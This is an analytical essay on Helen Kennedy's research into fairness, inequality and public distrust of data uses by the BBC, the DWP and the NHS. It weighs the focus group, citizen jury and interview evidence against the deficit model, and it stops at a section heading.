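# Helen Kennedy on fairness, inequality and trust in data-driven systems

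## Kennedy's argument and the terms it uses

Helen Kennedy is Professor of Digital Society at the University of Sheffield. For more than twenty years, she has studied how people experience digital technology in everyday life. According to the University of Sheffield's *Professor Helen Kennedy*, much of that work concerns digital inequalities of class, gender, race and disability. She directs Living With Data, a research programme on what it is like to live with data collection, AI and automation, and the Digital Good Network, a £4 million project on what a good digital society would look like. She often works with the organisations whose handling of data she studies, including the BBC and the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs most of the UK's welfare benefits.

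Public bodies and companies in the UK hold a great deal of data about people, and many people do not trust them with it. Kennedy argues that people often have good reasons for this distrust, based on what organisations do with data and how society has treated people like them. She thinks the common response of explaining the benefits better misunderstands the problem, and that organisations should deal with the reasons for distrust before they ask for trust.

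### The basic terms

*Datafication* means turning more and more of everyday life into data that organisations collect and act on. In *Living with Data*, Kennedy (2018) described it as putting numbers on things that people used to experience without them, such as friendships, fitness and travel. For example, a shopper who swipes a loyalty card when buying groceries adds to a record of what the household eats.

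Taylor, Kennedy and Oman (2023), in *Challenging assumptions about the relationship between awareness of and attitudes to data*, adopt *data uses* as shorthand for how institutions collect, analyse and share such records. In earlier papers, Kennedy uses "data practices" for much the same thing. For example, the BBC has required people to sign in to its main online services since 2018, and it uses what they watch to recommend programmes. A *data-driven system* is a service or decision process that runs on such data, with or without AI. The BBC's recommendation service is one, and so is a check that compares tax and benefit records to catch fraud.

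The *data trust deficit* is the finding that people trust institutions less with their data than they trust them in general. The phrase goes back to a poll for the Royal Statistical Society, Ipsos MORI's *Public attitudes to the use and sharing of their data* (2014). The pollsters asked 2,019 British adults to score institutions from 0 to 10, once for trust in general and once for trust to use data appropriately, and counted 8 or more as high trust. For GP surgeries, 49% expressed high trust in general and 41% high trust with data. For online retailers the figures were 30% and 13%. Many people seem willing to buy from a company like Amazon while disliking what it may do with the record of the purchase. The British government was an exception, with 10% expressing high trust in general and 13% high trust with data. Kennedy later took up the phrase in *The Data Trust Deficit*, one of the Association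 for Computing Machinery's TechBriefs, which are short bulletins intended to inform policymakers rather than advocate particular policies.

The data trust deficit is a measurement, and the *deficit model* is one explanation for it. According to this model, people distrust a technology because they know too little about it, and will come to trust it once they know more. A hospital is acting on the deficit model when it answers objections to the sharing of patient records with a leaflet on how record-sharing works. The leaflet may do some good, but it will do little for a patient who already knew how the sharing worked and objected anyway.

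### Three claims

Kennedy's argument comes down to three claims, each of which evidence could support or weaken.

1. Social position and lived experience shape how people see data uses.
2. Trust follows from judgements of fairness and trustworthiness more than from knowledge.
3. The remedy is therefore to change data uses, and not to persuade the public.

If the claim about social position is right, benefit claimants and comfortable professionals should see the same data use differently, and there are reasons to expect that they do. In *Complex ecologies of trust in data practices and data-driven systems*, Steedman, Kennedy and Jones (2020) cite earlier research in which wealthy and well-educated people showed more trust in strangers and in society at large. They also cite the political theorist Mark Warren, who argued that people with insecure lives trust less because a betrayal hurts them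 more. For example, a database error that delays a payment can leave a poor household without food when it would only annoy a richer one. Another reason is that the people who build the systems are often privileged and tend to build in their own view of the world.

The claim about knowledge is harder to pin down, because "knowledge" covers several things. Taylor and colleagues distinguish awareness that something happens from knowledge of the details. People in focus groups they cite were well aware that platforms collect data about them, but had a poor grasp of what the platforms collect, how, why and for whom. A survey might therefore find that awareness goes with distrust without showing how detailed knowledge would affect trust. Even so, Kennedy would be wrong if people who learned more about data uses generally came to trust them more, regardless of how fair they thought those uses were.

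The inference to a remedy in the third claim (the "therefore") rests partly on evidence about trust and partly on a view about what trust is good for. If a leaflet campaign did raise trust, that would count against Kennedy's account of where trust comes from, but it would not show that the campaign was a good idea, since the organisation behind it might not deserve that trust. If leaflets failed, better data uses might fail too, because people may not notice the improvement or may not believe in it.

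### Where the claims come from

Kennedy published *Living with Data* in the philosophy journal *Krisis*. Researchers in data studies, the field that examines the role of data in society, had already written a good deal about surveillance, discrimination and lost privacy. She complained that they had mostly looked at the powerful. Even those who studied attempts to democratise data tended to write about hackathons or about enthusiasts who tracked their own bodies with apps, and neither group is typical. With a few exceptions, nobody had asked people without special expertise how living with data felt or what would make it better. Activists who wanted fairer arrangements had to rely on what technical experts thought fair. Kennedy (2018) made the same point to policymakers in *Why understanding people's experiences of data matters for data futures*, a statement for a sociologists' event at the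 Treasury that November. She argued that talking to non-experts can call expert assumptions about fairness into question.

In the *Krisis* article she also asked researchers to take emotion seriously, and drew on a project about how people respond to charts and graphs. One participant wrote in her diary that a newspaper article on tax, full of numbers and pie charts, had left her feeling "confused and a bit stupid". A man who doubted his ability to read charts disliked most of what the researchers showed him. Another, who had a master's degree, felt that his training equipped him to judge the charts. Education clearly affected how people responded, and gender and class appeared to as well, so even private feelings about charts seemed to depend on a person's place in society.

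This is suggestive evidence at best about data uses, because reading a chart is very different from having a government department pass on your records. The other study Kennedy drew on dealt with councils, museums and companies that wanted statistics from social media. As she acknowledged, it concerned people at work rather than the public. The article mainly proposed a programme of research. In it, Kennedy was also more favourable to education than in her later work, suggesting that data literacy projects which paid attention to feelings might give people both confidence and understanding. Two years later, Steedman and colleagues wrote that the trustworthiness of data-driven systems needs to improve, not people's understanding of them.

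In 2020 Kennedy, Oman and colleagues on the Living With Data team reviewed about five years of academic research from around the world, along with UK reports from government, charities and business, for *Public understanding and perceptions of data practices*. They found widespread concern and patchy knowledge. People often held contradictory views, seeing benefits while fearing harm. Many kept using services they disliked because they felt unable to control where their data went, which some researchers call digital resignation. Trust varied with the use as well as the institution. For example, people trusted the police with their data but did not trust automated decisions in criminal justice.

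The reviewers concluded that social inequalities "play a major role" in how people experience data uses and therefore in how they see them. This is a strong claim based on fairly thin evidence, since they also reported that researchers were only beginning to pay attention to such differences. They left out studies of health data because good reviews of those already existed. That leaves a gap in an argument about trust, given that GPs and the NHS came top in the 2014 poll.

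The reviewers wrote that distrust is sometimes appropriate, because organisations have to earn trust. Kennedy took this further in *Should more public trust in data-driven systems be the goal?*, a post for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body on data and AI that the Nuffield Foundation set up. She argued that to understand the limits of public trust, we have to acknowledge how structural inequalities shape it. If people distrust a system because it has treated their community badly, it would be strange to aim for more trust without changing that treatment.

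In the University of Sheffield's *New survey finds high level of public concern*, Kennedy and her colleagues advise organisations to consider giving up data uses that consistently worry the public, such as sharing data originally meant for health purposes in ways that let companies profit. Kennedy adds that organisations should consult the public case by case, especially people badly affected by data uses.

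### Trustworthiness and informed refusal

The distinction between trust and trustworthiness is older than Kennedy's work, and its best-known advocate is the philosopher Onora O'Neill. Trust is an attitude towards a person or organisation, while trustworthiness is a property of that person or organisation. O'Neill argues that trust is valuable "only when directed to agents and activities that are trustworthy" (quoted in KCESP, 2023, slides for a talk on trustworthy AI).

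This allows for two kinds of mistake. The same patient can refuse to join a well-run medical register and give intimate details to an app that sells them. A campaign for more trust would correct the first mistake but encourage the second. We can't tell from a poll showing a rise in trust whether people have become less wary of well-run systems or more careless with bad ones, so Kennedy doubts that increasing trust overall is worth pursuing for its own sake.

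Few people in the field would disagree with O'Neill in principle. In a post published by techUK (2021), the trade association of the UK technology industry, the author argues that the goal should be trustworthiness rather than trust. The author also complains that policymakers and companies still tend to promote the benefits of data when they should be admitting the trade-offs.

The deficit model doesn't account well for what the sociologist Ruha Benjamin calls informed refusal, when people understand a study and decline to take part. Taylor and colleagues discuss her research on Black people's engagement with health projects, in which she looked at how informed consent is supposed to work. Researchers explain a study, and the person understands it and agrees. Benjamin objected that this treats "the transmission of information" as if it led to "the granting of permission". On the deficit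 model, a refusal is a sign that the explanation fell short, so the researchers should explain again. On Benjamin's reading, the person may already have understood the information and weighed it against what they know about how medicine and the state have treated people like them.

Informed refusal shows that understanding need not lead to trust, but Benjamin's cases cannot establish how often it fails to. Kennedy and her co-authors also draw on critics of science communication, who wrote that the link between understanding science and trusting it "remains unproven". This cannot establish how often either, because an unproven link may still exist.

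### The case for informing the public

A good version of the policy view that Kennedy opposes starts from the fact that people get things wrong. In the 2014 poll, about a third of respondents believed that the health service sold patient records to private companies, a belief that Ipsos MORI listed among the public's mistakes. Information can reduce distrust that comes from a false belief. People also have gaps in their knowledge. Taylor and colleagues cite a 2018 survey by the think tank Doteveryone, in which 68% of respondents knew that companies collect data about their online searches but only 17% knew that companies also collect what other people share about them.

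The case for transparency does not depend on people liking what they learn. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale wanted data-driven systems to be open so that citizens could scrutinise them and decide whether to take part. Data literacy projects teach the skills people need to understand what is disclosed. O'Neill's distinction also supports transparency, because people need evidence about who deserves their trust in order to place it well, and somebody has to provide that evidence in a usable form.

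Distrust may also harm the people Kennedy worries about most. The UK government's *Public attitudes to data and AI* warns that without justified trust, people may decline to join data-sharing schemes, leaving unrepresentative datasets that may lead to unfair outcomes. If a minority group stays out of a medical database, even for excellent reasons, doctors will know less about how to treat its members. I find no quick answer to this in Kennedy's argument, since changing how the database works is slow and patients fall ill in the meantime.

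British policy bodies have mostly held some version of this view. *Public trust and transparency* (2020), from the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, called for a legal duty of transparency on public bodies whose algorithms significantly influence important decisions about individuals. It also warned against assuming that greater transparency will inevitably raise trust. The centre commissioned BritainThinks' *Trust in Data* (2021) when it wanted to make the public more aware of the benefits of responsible data use. The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK Thinks About AI*, which draws on a 2025 survey, asks how government can both improve attitudes to AI and build justified trust, so that adoption speeds up.

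Taylor and colleagues summarise critics who say that transparency is very hard to achieve and that organisations can use it for show. These critics add that calling for a high-risk system to be transparent can imply that the system should exist. Critics of data literacy object that it tends to teach individuals technical skills but not how to question the system or work with others to change it.

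In the 2020 review, Kennedy and her colleagues recommended clear communication and transparency to policymakers and practitioners, but she disagrees with the policy view about the purpose of openness. If an organisation publishes an honest account of its data uses and trust falls, someone who wanted to raise trust has failed. For Kennedy, the disclosure may still have served its purpose, and the next step is to change how the data is used.

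Two results from the 2014 poll show how hard it is to separate the positions. With no mention of safeguards, 33% of respondents favoured sharing as much data as possible within government. When told that nobody could identify them from the data, 55% did. The rise could reflect either the added information or the safeguard it described, which is a feature of the data use itself. Support for sharing anonymised data with companies that wanted to improve their products was 26%, and 27% when strict controls were promised. Perhaps people did not believe in the controls, or perhaps they objected to who would benefit, which explaining the controls could not change.

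Neither result shows whether people who know more about data uses trust them more. Taylor and colleagues found that researchers had rarely studied awareness and attitudes together, so supporters and critics of the deficit model had been arguing largely without the relevant data. Taylor's team designed a survey of 2,000 UK adults to collect it.

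## Focus groups and a citizen jury on the BBC's use of audience data

Surveys can measure whether awareness goes with distrust, but they rarely record how people reach their opinions, which Kennedy had already studied on a smaller scale. In 2018, the year the BBC's sign-in requirement began, she and her colleagues Robin Steedman and Rhianne Jones held 11 focus groups with 68 people in two cities in the north of England. They asked what people understood about the data that signing in produces, how they felt about it, and whether they would prefer other ways of managing it. *Approaching public perceptions of datafication through the lens of inequality* (Kennedy, Steedman and Jones, 2020) reports the findings on understanding and feeling, and Steedman and colleagues wrote up those on trust.

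The researchers chose cities with a lot of poverty and ethnic diversity where relatively few people signed in. They held groups at a technology centre for unemployed people, an arts centre for people with learning disabilities, a vocational college and an African Caribbean arts centre. Other groups included a women's craft group, a class of English learners, a British Asian family and university staff. Of the 68 participants, 48 were white British, 19 were 65 or older, and ten had what the researchers call mild learning disabilities, in which they include autism and ADHD. The researchers found most groups through local organisations, and the rest through personal contacts and university volunteer lists.

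Jones worked for BBC R&D, the broadcaster's research department. The article on inequality names a research council as its funder, but a university repository's entry for Kennedy and colleagues lists the BBC as a funder. There is little sign that this softened the findings. The researchers report plenty of hostility to the BBC, and the trust article ends with the question of whether organisations that want trust should store personal data at all.

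In each session, the researchers asked people what they already knew, told them more, and then asked how they felt about it. For example, they explained that the BBC records which programmes people watch and monitors what they write about it on social media. They described benefits the BBC claimed, such as better recommendations, and worries from online forums, such as the BBC using sign-in data to pursue people without a TV licence. The feelings they recorded were therefore partly reactions to their own explanations, which is hard to avoid when few people have thought about a subject before.

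### Age, disability and poverty

Most participants under 35 understood why the BBC wanted them to sign in, and few minded. Their main complaint was having to do it too often. Participants aged 65 or over usually understood less. Eight of the 19 did not use services like iPlayer, YouTube or Spotify every week, compared with one of the 28 younger people. Many of the older participants still had strong feelings, mostly suspicion and fear. Marilyn, who was over 75, wanted to understand the services her grandchildren used but felt she lacked the mental ability. When the conversation turned to what might happen to her data, she said she didn't trust anybody.

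Kennedy and colleagues conclude that people do not need to understand a data use to have a view of it. That seems right, but it is weak evidence against the deficit model. The older participants knew less and were more suspicious, as the model predicts, and the researchers themselves attribute the younger people's more positive feelings to their greater knowledge. They argue that some participants could not follow how personalisation works, so projects that only try to improve understanding may not help them. This is a good practical objection to relying on leaflets, but it leaves open whether knowledge would reassure the people who could understand it.

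Julia, a Polish woman aged 25 to 34, is a better example for Kennedy's argument. She stopped using iPlayer when signing in became compulsory, because she thought a public service broadcaster should not collect data without informed consent. She kept her Netflix subscription because she did not hold a commercial company to the same standard. A clearer account of how recommendations work would probably not have brought her back, because she was objecting on the basis of what the BBC owes the public.

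Younger people with mild learning disabilities complicated the pattern by age. Nearly all of them used personalised services, but they struggled to understand some data uses and had largely negative feelings about what happens to data online. Ryan, for example, did not know why the BBC asked for his postcode. He thought that signing in should need only an email address and a password, and he didn't want to give his postcode because he feared that someone could use it to track him. His argument is reasonable, and it doesn't depend on knowing how the BBC chooses what to recommend.

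But Ryan also liked having to log in, because he thought it was safer and kept other people from knowing his business. A password keeps strangers out of an account, but logging in also lets the BBC connect what he watches to him. His partial understanding made him more comfortable with logging in, though it also made him warier of another part of the system.

Poverty had a different effect. The researchers think that shame about being excluded silenced some participants. At the centre for unemployed people, Jason talked readily about the newspapers he read but withdrew when the discussion moved to data. He had no regular access to a computer or smart device outside the centre. Chris, who had come late from an appointment at the job centre, answered questions about data by talking about being too poor for a TV licence. Shame is a possible explanation, but Jason may simply have had little to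 say about services he couldn't use. In the same article, the researchers fault an earlier study for taking people's silence about data gathering as a sign that they had no strong feelings, and taking silence as a sign of shame is risky for the same reason.

The researchers asked Brenda, a retired woman from the craft group, whether the BBC should use sign-in data to check who had paid for a licence. She thought the people who hadn't paid were probably young and couldn't pay because there were no jobs for them. She didn't much care how the BBC checked, but it bothered her that poor people faced a charge they could not afford. Virginia, who was over 75, did not object to signing in, but she pointed out that she could afford a licence, so nobody would come knocking on her door.

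The possibility they discussed has since become more concrete. In January 2026, The Independent reported that the BBC was working on ways to link individual accounts to households, partly to identify where a licence might be needed. Linking accounts may not catch many people who evade the fee. Hibbs (2026), in *BBC considers closing iPlayer to people not paying for TV licence*, quoted a BBC executive who said that the vast majority of evasion was not on iPlayer.

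Brenda's answer shows what a focus group can add, because a questionnaire asking whether such checks were acceptable might have recorded her as indifferent and missed her objection. But the researchers picked the 68 participants for their circumstances, so the groups cannot show how many viewers agree with her. They also cannot isolate what caused her view, because she was older, disabled and short of money, and had never signed in to iPlayer.

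Some participants also considered other people's needs. Marilyn was the harshest critic of personalisation in her group, but she thought older people who had trouble getting about would appreciate it. Her group felt the BBC should offer it because a public broadcaster is supposed to serve everyone. This fits Kennedy's view that people judge data uses by whether they seem fair, and not only by what they themselves might gain or lose.

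Race and gender did not emerge as important. Kennedy and colleagues warn against reading much into this, since a more ethnically diverse sample might have given different results. They had also asked about a fairly mundane use of data, and people might have said more about race, gender or poverty if asked about welfare decisions.

### Complex ecologies of trust

Sociologists often distinguish particular trust, which people place in their family or their own group, from generalised trust, which they extend to strangers and large institutions. Steedman and colleagues found that their participants did not fit neatly into such types. James trusted the BBC with his data because it had been around for a long time and because he knew people who worked there. Patricia distrusted it because of a news story about a presenter that had nothing to do with data. Brian thought the BBC meant its privacy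 promise but doubted that it could keep data safe, a view he called the "cock-up theory", as opposed to the conspiracy theory.

The researchers call such combinations *complex ecologies of trust*, meaning that trust in a data use arises from several related factors: who is trusting, whom or what they trust, in what context, and how far that trust is deserved. Brian trusted the BBC's intentions but worried about the wider system of companies and networks through which data passes, so he distrusted the BBC's data handling. Patricia distrusted it too, but for a different reason. Better security might reassure Brian but would not reassure Patricia. We could easily miss this difference if we sorted people only by type or amount of trust.

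Brian's reasoning may also help explain the data trust deficit, since people can trust an institution without trusting its ability to protect their data. Other participants showed no deficit. Whether they trusted or distrusted the BBC as a whole, they felt the same way about its use of data.

The concept works better as a warning against simple explanations than as an explanation, because it doesn't specify which factors matter most, or when. It is also hard to think of a result that would count against it.

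Steedman and colleagues give examples of data uses that people have good reason to distrust, including the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users, and reports of racism in algorithms that US courts use. They also quote the philosopher Annette Baier, who thought that breaking down trust can sometimes be morally right. One participant, a Norwegian student called Erik, trusted the BBC's intentions but sensibly took data breaches at other companies as evidence that it could suffer one too. Other fears were vaguer. When a teenager or young adult in the British Asian family said she couldn't see how being online was dangerous, her older relatives struggled to tell her. They may have been right to worry, but it is hard to know how to address such a vague concern.

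The most awkward finding for Kennedy is that trust showed no clear pattern by age, disability or poverty. The researchers found some trust, some distrust and some scepticism across all the groups. Yet the article on inequality uses Marilyn's remark about not trusting anybody to illustrate how negative older people felt. Both findings could be true if older people were more afraid of data gathering in general but as divided as everyone else about the BBC. The researchers do not offer this explanation, and 68 people are too few to settle the question. The discussions give some support to the claim that social position shapes how people see data uses, but little to the more specific claim that it shapes trust.

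### The personal data store

One answer to people's distrust of organisations with their data is a *personal data store*, which lets people hold their own data and decide who may use it. BBC R&D was experimenting with the idea at the time. Living With Data's *How is data used on BBC Box?* describes one of the BBC's prototypes, which combined data about what people watched and listened to and let them control who had access.

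Participants generally preferred the idea to the current arrangement. Leyla, a student, called it fair because people could refuse to share data without losing the service. But many doubted they would have time to use it. Estrella thought it was a great idea but said she would never use it. Melissa explained that each time a company asked for data, she would have to work out how the company might use the data and whether that could hurt her. She wouldn't have time to do this properly, so she would click yes, as most people do now.

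Others worried about security, especially with so much information in one place. All 12 members of one group doubted that a store could be secure, but they could hear one another, so this is weaker evidence than 12 separate answers would be. Brian worried that a company with permission to look at his data could quietly copy it into its own database, and he thought only legal protection could prevent this.

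Steedman and colleagues conclude that remedies for a single institution or individual are not enough. The BBC can improve its own conduct, but it cannot prevent the breaches elsewhere that make its audience nervous. Individuals can refuse a request, but they cannot police what happens after they agree to one. The researchers therefore favour better regulation and suggest that collective arrangements, such as data cooperatives, may work better than personal ones. The participants gave them good reasons to doubt the personal data store, but less reason to expect the alternatives to succeed. Only a few mentioned regulation, and nobody offered a noteworthy alternative when asked.

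The BBC continued to experiment with personal data stores. Lewington's *Watch parties get a privacy focus with BBC trial* describes a 2022 service that gave each user a "data pod" for watching programmes with friends online. *Understanding User Perceptions of Personal Data Stores* (Theys, Mechant and colleagues, 2025) reports that the BBC's experiments never reached full deployment and that few people anywhere have taken up such tools. Theys and colleagues asked 2,335 people in Flanders to judge written descriptions of possible uses, and had 17 people try a mock-up. The 17 were more willing than the survey respondents to use a store and share data through it. The comparison is rough because the groups were so different, but it suggests that the BBC participants, who had only heard the idea described, might have liked it more if they had tried it.

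### The citizen jury

In the summer of 2019, the same three researchers put similar questions to a citizen jury. Citizen juries bring together a mixed group of people to hear evidence, discuss it and make a recommendation, often over several days and with a range of experts. This one lasted a single day, and the University of Sheffield had announced the project only as "enhanced focus groups" with elements of citizen juries. *Researching Public Trust in Datafication* (Kennedy, Steedman and Jones, 2022) describes the jury.

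A market research company recruited 12 jurors of various ages, ethnicities and backgrounds, and each received a £70 voucher. The jurors had to agree on criteria for ethical, just and trusted data-driven systems. Kennedy and Jones were the two expert witnesses, and Steedman ran the discussion.

The jurors wrote down their feelings at several points in the day. They began by discussing personalised services, voice assistants, data scoring and facial recognition. After this discussion they were more worried than before, and none felt more positive. Kennedy then gave a 20-minute talk on five benefits, including better understanding and the removal of human error and bias, and five risks, including surveillance, inaccuracy and discrimination. Most jurors came away with mixed feelings. Learning and talking about data uses didn't make these 12 people uniformly more trusting, contrary to what a simple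 version of the deficit model would predict.

In the afternoon, Jones presented five ways of managing data, with arguments for and against each, and the jurors ranked them.

| Rank | Approach | What attracted jurors | What worried them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opting out of data collection | Easy, and lets people decide for themselves | What happens to data already collected; loss of benefits, such as for health |
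| 2 | Personal data store | Control over one's own data | Having everything in one place |
| 3 | Existing terms of service | Careful readers know what they are agreeing to | Few people read the terms, and companies know it |
| 4 | An independent person or body in charge | Experts make the decisions | Cost and practicality |
| 5 | Data collective | Democratic, and serves a shared interest | Whether it would work without experts |

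The jurors ranked the collective last and two individual options first, which fits poorly with the suggestion that collective arrangements may be the better remedy. The jurors' preferences don't show which approach would work best, though, and some jurors considered combining a collective with expert management. The existing terms of service came last in the survey by Hartman, Kennedy and colleagues in *Public perceptions of good data management*, but did better with the jurors. Kennedy and colleagues think this is because the jurors spent so long on the practical difficulties of introducing anything new.

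The jurors' final criteria were transparency and accountability, security, individual control, regulation with sanctions, and "human fail-safes", meaning that people should always be able to step in. One juror wrote that they would confidently call the systems just and trusted if the most important criteria were in force. This is close to Kennedy's view that trust should follow from better systems, but the juror had spent the day with researchers who hold that view.

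The researchers acknowledge that they influenced the jurors. The last risk in Kennedy's talk was technological dependency, the tendency to defer to data-driven systems because they seem objective, and most of the questions afterwards were about it. The jurors then added six criteria to their list, four of which directly addressed this risk, such as the need for human oversight. None of the six made the top five that morning, but human fail-safes were on the final list. Steedman also helped to word the criteria, and a juror who worked in financial services influenced the others' views on credit scoring.

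Kennedy and colleagues argue that in one sense it was not a problem that they served as witnesses themselves, because no expert is neutral and any other witnesses would also have shaped the discussion. This defence understates the weakness of the design. Outside witnesses would have had biases too, but readers could more easily have distinguished the jurors' conclusions from the researchers'. A second jury that heard the same risks in a different order would have given some idea of how much Kennedy's talk influenced the demand for human fail-safes.

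## Interviews and focus groups on welfare, health and broadcasting data

After the BBC studies, Kennedy and her colleagues on Living With Data's main project also asked people about the welfare system and the NHS, which many of them depend on. The researchers spoke to 112 UK residents in interviews and focus groups, all by phone or video call because of the pandemic.

The researchers wanted to know how inequality affects people's views, so they recruited people from a wide range of backgrounds. In *What ifs*, Ditchfield, Oman and colleagues (2024) report that 85% of participants came from at least one disadvantaged group and 46% from two or more. Women counted as a disadvantaged group, so these figures do not mean most participants were poor. Several of the participants quoted in the paper had household incomes of £50,000 or more.

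Each session covered two or three of these six data uses:

| Organisation | Data use | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| DWP | Confirm Your Identity | A way for people on Universal Credit to prove who they are online |
| DWP | Dynamic Trust Hub | A project on extra security checks when people log in |
| NHS | Covid-19 Data Store | A national store of data for organisations coordinating the response to the pandemic |
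| NHS | Antibiotic prescribing project | Research that matched and re-used health data |
| BBC | BBC Box | The BBC's prototype personal data store |
| BBC | Own It | An app that assessed what children typed on their phones and sent them alerts or advice |

Living With Data acknowledges that contacts at the DWP and the BBC chose the examples from their own organisations. The DWP's contacts chose two identity checks rather than, say, a system for detecting benefit fraud, which participants might have judged more harshly.

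A designer turned the team's account of each data use into a diagram, so participants knew roughly how it worked before they gave an opinion. Tim Davies of Connected by Data, an organisation that promotes public participation in decisions about data, saw the team present its findings. Davies (2022), in *Data Power Conference 2022*, explains that some diagrams had blurred areas because the researchers could not always find out what happened to data between its collection and its final use.

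### The welfare identity check

Claimants of Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes, have to prove who they are. Confirm Your Identity let them do this online. It involved HMRC, the tax authority; Government Gateway, a registration system for online public services; and financial agencies such as TransUnion, which hold records on most people. The Dynamic Trust Hub explored checks that would run in the background when someone entered a password, using details such as the time of day, the device and the rhythm of their typing.

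Kennedy asks whether claimants can trust the department, whereas the department uses "trust" to mean its own trust in claimants. DWP Digital's *Why identity and trust are so important for DWP's digital transformation* (2019) lists three components of this trust: a secure session, verified data and confidence that the right person is using the service.

Participants soon thought of people who might fail. Tahira, a charity worker, could see some need for extra security but mostly saw more bureaucracy. She knew many people with three jobs, and thought someone logging in at odd hours between shifts would face extra checks. Huso, a teacher, said many people in her community relied on the library for internet access, where others could see their screens. Rosie, a physiotherapist, said a government system had taken her and her husband "forever", although both had degrees and spoke English as their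 first language. She dreaded to think how someone without those advantages would manage. Kerry, a public sector consultant, had spent an evening struggling with Government Gateway, and felt rage at the thought of a single mother having to do the same to feed her children.

All four were imagining other people's difficulties. Participants in a separate public dialogue on digital identity did the same, and also worried about people whose first language is not English, according to Computer Weekly's *DSIT publishes results of public digital identity trust consultation*. *Digital Identity* (2020), a report on consultation sessions from Royal Holloway, University of London, provides more direct evidence. For some people, a passport or provisional driving licence was too expensive, as were a device and an internet connection. Some participants described digital services as adversarial and very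 stressful. People with little financial history would probably have trouble too, because an agency like TransUnion lacks the records needed to check their answers.

The Government Digital Service (GDS, 2026) acknowledged that the existing ways to prove identity for GOV.UK One Login, which were an app, online security questions and a visit to a Post Office, would not work for everyone. Government teams have since created more security questions from data that the DWP already holds. These may help a claimant who has no passport, but probably not one who struggles to remember such details under stress, which was part of Kerry's complaint. The new questions also complicate the case against data uses, because the government is using more data about people without documents to try to include them.

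Claimants may see the checks differently from people who have never claimed. Ditchfield and colleagues do not describe any of these four speakers as a claimant. Davies reports that Universal Credit recipients in the project's survey were more likely than other people to trust how the DWP uses data. Perhaps recipients remember getting through the check, while outsiders picture someone failing it. People who failed may also have given up on claiming, in which case the survey would not have counted them as recipients. Or recipients may find it uncomfortable to distrust an organisation that pays their rent. The researchers' evidence does not distinguish between these explanations. In any case, sympathetic outsiders seem to be a poor guide to what recipients think, though they may still be right about who gets left out.

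### Fairness and equity

The Dynamic Trust Hub could apply the same checks to everyone and still cause more trouble for Tahira's shift workers than for people who work office hours. *Equity* means accounting for these unequal starting positions, for example by offering shift workers another way to prove who they are.

Some critics think equity is a better standard than fairness for judging data uses. They say talk of fairness ignores the power relationships that produce harm, or that "fairness" is a "floating signifier", a term with no specific meaning. For example, the DWP could adjust an identity check until it wrongly rejected the same share of every ethnic group, and call the result fair, without asking why people in poverty must prove themselves so often or who decided that they should.

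In *How people connect fairness and equity when they talk about data uses*, Kennedy, Ditchfield, Oman and colleagues (2024) cite Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein for the view that equity does more than fairness to recognise harms. They reply that such criticisms of fairness rarely consider what the words mean in everyday life. Their 112 participants connected fairness and equity, and the researchers take this to show that it matters who gets to define what is fair. They propose that linking the two ideas is "a kind of everyday data solidarity".

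This is a good reply to anyone who thinks talking about fairness is a way of avoiding politics. A researcher who dismissed complaints of unfairness as shallow would miss much of what people say about inequality.

It does less to answer the charge of vagueness. If people use "fair" both for identical treatment and for making allowances, a DWP manager and Tahira could agree that the check must be fair while wanting incompatible things. Jill, another participant, thought the Own It app could be "unfair" because its algorithm might wrongly alert a perfectly happy child about bullying. Her worry was about accuracy, which is a third concern. *This Thing Called Fairness* (Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues, 2019) describes similar confusion between academic disciplines and proposes analysing what people mean by the word to find out where they misunderstand each other and where they really disagree.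 That seems more useful than switching to "equity", since people can also disagree about what equity requires.

The reply to the critics' point about power mostly shows that ordinary people use the word "fairness" differently from the organisations the critics have in mind. A department can still promise fairness in a narrow sense, whatever the public means by it. In the remarks that Ditchfield and colleagues quote, participants also talked more about who would suffer than about who was in charge. But Tahira said the login checks amounted to being "managed or observed", and Ellis, a data analyst, was concerned about who would decide what Own It flagged as a problem.

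"Sympathy" describes most of what the researchers found more accurately than "solidarity". People did care about groups other than their own, and Davies notes that members of one disadvantaged group were often more concerned about the effects on another, but expressing concern in an interview requires no sacrifice. The policy paper *Data Solidarity* argues that individual control over data is not enough, and that everyone benefits from collective measures such as support for people harmed by data uses and fair taxation of digital business. When Davies asked the Living With Data team whether participants had imagined acting together, the panel replied that collective agency was more a "utopian ideal" that the researchers had projected onto some of what they heard. Participants had talked about individual resistance, such as refusing to use a sports club's biometric register.

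### Past experience and imagined futures

Participants often judged a use of data by thinking about hypothetical situations. Ditchfield and colleagues call these thoughts "what ifs". Some were about how other people would cope, such as the single mother Kerry mentioned, and others were about what might happen to the data later.

The researchers explained that the BBC might share anonymous data from Own It with universities to help improve the app. Louisa, thinking of her own daughter, imagined someone using the research to target groups of children who shared an interest. Ellis knew that Greenpeace had appeared on a UK counter-terrorism list and wondered whether the app might treat a child's interest in climate change as a warning sign. Ellis, who is nonbinary and bisexual, also worried about what the app would flag if society became less tolerant of LGBT people.

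In a London School of Economics blog post, Oman, Ditchfield and Kennedy describe a gay man they call Matthew. He recognised that census data on sexual orientation could help to plan services, but he feared that a future right-wing government could use the data to find and arrest him. He pointed out that such things had happened before.

This is some of Kennedy's best evidence against the deficit model. Matthew could read an accurate leaflet on who can see census data today, understand it perfectly, and still have good reason to worry about what the next government will do. Strict legal limits on re-use might reassure him more, although a later government could repeal them.

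Ditchfield and colleagues also dispute the common view that people imagine things to fill gaps in their knowledge, because their participants still asked "what if" just after receiving an explanation. But nobody can know how a future government will treat a dataset, so even a perfect explanation would have left Matthew with a gap to fill. Lewis, who imagined someone hijacking Own It to capture what children typed, said he would want to know "quite a bit more" about the app. Oman and colleagues had themselves written in their blog post that participants imagined things "to fill in assumed gaps". The interviews show that people still imagine things after being given information, but not that better information would leave what they imagine unchanged.

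Past experience clearly influenced some of these thoughts. Rosie and Kerry had struggled with government websites, and Tahira may have been drawing on her charity work. Oman and colleagues suggest that past scandals over misuse and security breaches may lead people to assume they are not getting the full story, but they say this needs more research.

People also objected to current arrangements for health data. According to the University of Sheffield's *Majority of public don't want use of their personal data to result...*, they were particularly concerned about the involvement of companies like Amazon and Palantir in the NHS Covid-19 Data Store. People were often confused about what companies did with health data. The project concluded that clearer communication might reduce the confusion but would not reduce the concern, because people disliked companies profiting from data that the NHS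 had gathered for the social good.

### From unfairness to distrust

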